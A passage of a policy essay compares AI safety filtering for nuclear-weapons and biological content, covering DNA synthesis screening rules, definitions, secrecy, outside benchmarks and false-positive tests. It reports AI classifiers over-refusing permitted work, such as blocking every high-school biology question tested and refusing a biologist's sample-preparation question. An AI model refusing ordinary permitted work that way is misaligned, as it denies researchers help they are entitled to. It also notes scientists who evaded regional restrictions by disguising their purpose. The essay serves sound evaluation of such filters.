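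A separate policy covers synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new rules the White House issued in November 2026 for screening these orders. Scientists with federal life science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and check orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST, the federal standards institute, will maintain the list of these sequences and test the screening software. The rules take full effect in October 2027 and do not cover privately funded buyers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

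Some researchers have also proposed sorting biological data into tiers. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the small part that could best teach an AI model what makes a pathogen dangerous. This would be the closest thing in biology to a classification system, though it would restrict data sets rather than ideas.

### Clarity of the definition

The nuclear field has a clearer definition of what to filter than biology does, though the difference is smaller than the statute suggests. The detailed design of nuclear explosives, one of the areas presumed secret, is easy to recognize, so a developer can block requests for it without knowing any secrets.

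Biology has moved from a list of organisms to a broader but vague definition. Scientists can easily check whether an organism is on a list, but a list misses a harmless microbe that someone has made dangerous. The new policy covers such a microbe, but it requires scientists to predict an experiment's outcome and its effect on society.

The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) calls the new policy "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, but many scientists disagree. Even some who favor tighter regulation fear that the wording will make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, as quoted in Huxiu's Chinese-language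 report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025 under the president's order, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Definitions also change more often in biology than in the nuclear field, where the core of the Restricted Data definition has barely changed since 1954. In 2010, federal guidance asked DNA suppliers to look for sequences unique to regulated agents. According to ASPR, the 2023 revision covered any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an unregulated agent. The 2024 framework started again from the regulated lists, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, and the 2026 policy makes NIST responsible for defining these sequences.

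The definition of Restricted Data makes clear which nuclear information is secret, but a filter has to identify dangerous help. Although the seven outcomes in the biology policy are vaguer, they describe harm directly, so a developer could turn "helping an agent spread" into a rule about requests more easily than "Restricted Data".

### Sharing the criteria

Secrecy makes expert advice harder to use for nuclear filters than for biological ones. A virologist can usually tell an AI developer why a request is worrying, and the developer can repeat the explanation to the engineers who train the filter. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter in August 2026, experts inside and outside the company could read the draft and suggest exceptions. Nuclear experts can comment on a draft too, but those with access to classified information cannot explain any objection that depends on it.

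Companies can cooperate openly on DNA screening. By late 2025, according to EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, NIST had a test data set for screening software and pass/fail standards that companies generally supported. Competing companies can therefore measure their software against the same test. The consortium also wanted NIST to work with companies on a definition based on what a sequence does rather than which organism it comes from. Nothing similar exists for nuclear filters, and as far as the public knows, NNSA has shared its list of risk indicators with only one company.

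Biologists keep some things secret too. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for DNA screening by 2030. One is "strategic ambiguity", which means that published information should leave enough doubt that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

Secrecy about how a filter works can also make it more precise. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden restrictions on using it to develop rival AI models, which it expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Users objected, and within 48 hours the company promised to make the restrictions visible. According to thezvi, Anthropic warned that this would cause more false positives for a while, because people can test a visible filter to find its limits, so the company has to leave a wider margin. A nuclear filter that only monitors conversations avoids this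 problem, since users get no sign that it has flagged anything. But any developer can hide a filter this way, whether or not the law makes the subject secret.

Sharing is easier for nuclear developers in one respect, because NNSA can speak for the government. In biology, the health, agriculture, commerce and intelligence agencies all have a role, and a company that consulted each of them could get different answers. The advantage comes from having one responsible agency, which Congress could create for biology without classifying anything.

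### Overlap between legitimate and harmful requests

Filtering is harder in biology than in the nuclear field because requests to work with something dangerous are often an ordinary part of medicine. Vaccine researchers grow the pathogens they want to protect people from, and drug developers study poisons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

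In a 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity that it had found in 30 days of use. According to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026), the five cases it published involved working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic couldn't be certain whether they meant harm. If investigators can't determine intent from whole conversations and account histories, a filter with seconds to decide will often get it wrong.

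Nuclear weapons design is easier to filter than dangerous biology because no civilian job requires designing a nuclear explosive. But in reprocessing, enrichment and inertial fusion, civilian and weapons content are as hard to separate as they are in biology. Far fewer people work in those fields than in biology and medicine, so a mistaken rule inconveniences fewer people, and an AI company can verify their employers more easily.

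Secrecy does little to explain why nuclear content is easier to filter than biological content. The design of nuclear explosives would have no civilian use even if every weapons document were public, and classifying vaccine research would not make it easier to distinguish from weapons research.

### Public benchmarks and outside review

Outsiders can examine biology filters much more closely than nuclear ones. They have refusal tests such as *RefusalBench* and *BioSecBench-Refusal* for biology, while no public benchmark isolates civilian nuclear questions. They can also read detailed results of companies' own biology tests and disagree with the conclusions.

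The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which Anthropic asked small teams of biologists to plan a research project with help from Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but the teams finished in 16 hours. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its higher threshold for biological risk, though it was a close call. Thezvi read the same results and thought the model had probably crossed the threshold in substance. Readers can judge between these arguments, but they can't do the same for nuclear weapons because neither the results nor Anthropic's conclusion is public.

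*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's filters complicated even open testing by outside evaluators. When Fable fell back to a weaker model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch was recorded in a separate log. Evaluators who didn't search the log could mistake the weaker model's answers for Fable's. But they could find and correct this problem, which nobody outside the partnership can do for the nuclear filter. The ability of outsiders to check for errors is biological filtering's biggest advantage, because secret criteria limit auditing.

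### How far physical materials limit misuse

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Governments own or license these plants, and inspectors watch many of them, so even a perfect answer from a chatbot would leave someone without the material.

Biological material is easier to get than nuclear material. Pathogens exist in nature and reproduce, so a small sample can become a large one. Anthropic lists cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and common laboratory equipment as reasons materials are becoming less of an obstacle. Growing and handling a dangerous organism still takes skill, but AI models increasingly provide practical guidance. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

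DNA screening is meant to create an obstacle in biology like the one that the need for nuclear material creates, but it won't be as strong. Even under the 2030 goals that Monrad and colleagues propose, only a little more than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers. The NTI article recommends that Congress require screening by every supplier that sells in the United States, and bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers.

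A nuclear filter can therefore be less strict than a biological one. A general explanation of fission does almost no harm if the reader can't get fissile material, so a developer can answer such questions freely and accept that a few of the people asking have bad intentions. The developer has less room for error in biology, where a person with a modest laboratory might be able to act on detailed advice.

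The argument from scarcity doesn't apply to governments that already have fissile material, or to a group that has stolen some. Scarcity also makes help with producing the material the most valuable kind of nuclear help, because most would-be proliferators are stuck at that step. A developer who relaxes filtering because material is scarce should be correspondingly careful with questions about enrichment and reprocessing.

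Officials keep critical details of enrichment secret, and enriched material would probably be less scarce if they didn't. But the main barriers to producing it are the cost and visibility of enrichment plants, together with inspections and export controls.

### Why secrecy helps least where filters need it most

The nuclear field thus has an advantage over biology in definition, overlap and materials, but a disadvantage in sharing criteria and outside review. Secrecy explains only part of the advantage in definition and very little of the advantages in overlap and materials, but it causes most of the disadvantage in sharing and review.

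A critic of classification could also argue that much of the early knowledge of nuclear weapons is already public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, partly to show scientists what they could discuss openly. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. Officials judged the result credible. A filter that blocked only classified information would have let through nearly everything those physicists read.

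This argument is strong against treating secrecy as a test of danger, but weaker against using the government's experts. The people who judged that experiment needed access to the secrets to know whether the design would work, and NNSA's staff need the same access to tell a useful answer from an impressive but wrong one. Classification concentrates these experts in a few institutions that a company can approach, though it also limits what they can tell the company.

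The critic's best point is that the secrecy rules give little help with the hardest cases. They would often allow detailed help with a reprocessing plant, even though it could matter a great deal to a weapons program. The rules are clearest on the design of explosives, but developers hardly need them there because they would block such requests anyway.

In hard cases, a nuclear filter has to assess purpose and level of detail, just as a biology filter does. Its developers could borrow methods from biology filtering, where companies have more experience separating professional requests from harmful ones without an official boundary between the two.

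### What blocked users report in each field

Biologists' experience of AI filters has been uneven. In 2025 an Anthropic executive said of biological misuses, "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious," in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company's filters at the time still blocked about a fifth of the harmless questions in a graduate-level biology set.

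The blocking became much broader in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It did this deliberately, because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An outside test, seconds0, in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a public academic benchmark to the model:

| Subject | Questions | Blocked by Fable 5 |
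|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are small, but 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely unless the filter blocked at least about 80 percent of such questions. The filter also blocked more high-school biology than virology, so it was reacting to the subject rather than the danger. These results may not hold in the future, because Anthropic can change the filter at any time.

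Anthropic first reported that its August update reduced biology fallbacks in general by 85 percent. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it applied the figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters to professionals because the update still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

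Working scientists still ran into refusals that autumn. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a molecular biologist asked several models to explain a method of preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four models with published weights, two of which got the highest grade. The blogger also found Claude's filters erratic. In one week, Opus refused a basic question about DNA structure but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. This is one researcher's experience, but it suggests that over-blocking can send legitimate users to models whose developers can't monitor their use.

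Other developers have the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and it offers selected institutions less restricted access. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its own program for biologists.

The nuclear evidence is too thin for a fair comparison:

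| Evidence | Biology | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test of a deployed filter | 32 of 45 questions in high-school biology, college chemistry and medicine blocked | None published |
| Developer's own test | Biology fallbacks down about 85% in August 2026 | No flags on roughly 81 benign invented prompts in August 2025 |
| Mistakes on real conversations | Widespread blocking, acknowledged by Anthropic | Some conversations about the news flagged, number unpublished |
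| Professionals' accounts | Several, including detailed examples | None found |
| Vetted access for professionals | Offered by Anthropic and OpenAI | None announced |

This table does not prove that secrecy made the nuclear filter more precise, because the filters and their tests also differed in other ways. Anthropic made its biology filter broad because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it has published no comparable finding for nuclear weapons. The biology filter blocks or reroutes requests, while Anthropic has described the nuclear one only as monitoring. The nuclear test used clear-cut invented prompts, and the outside biology test used ordinary exam questions.

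The outside test also worked only because users can see when the biology filter blocks them. Only Anthropic can measure how often a silent nuclear filter flags legitimate questions. It could run both filters on the same sample of ordinary conversations and publish, for each field, the share of legitimate questions flagged and the share blocked.
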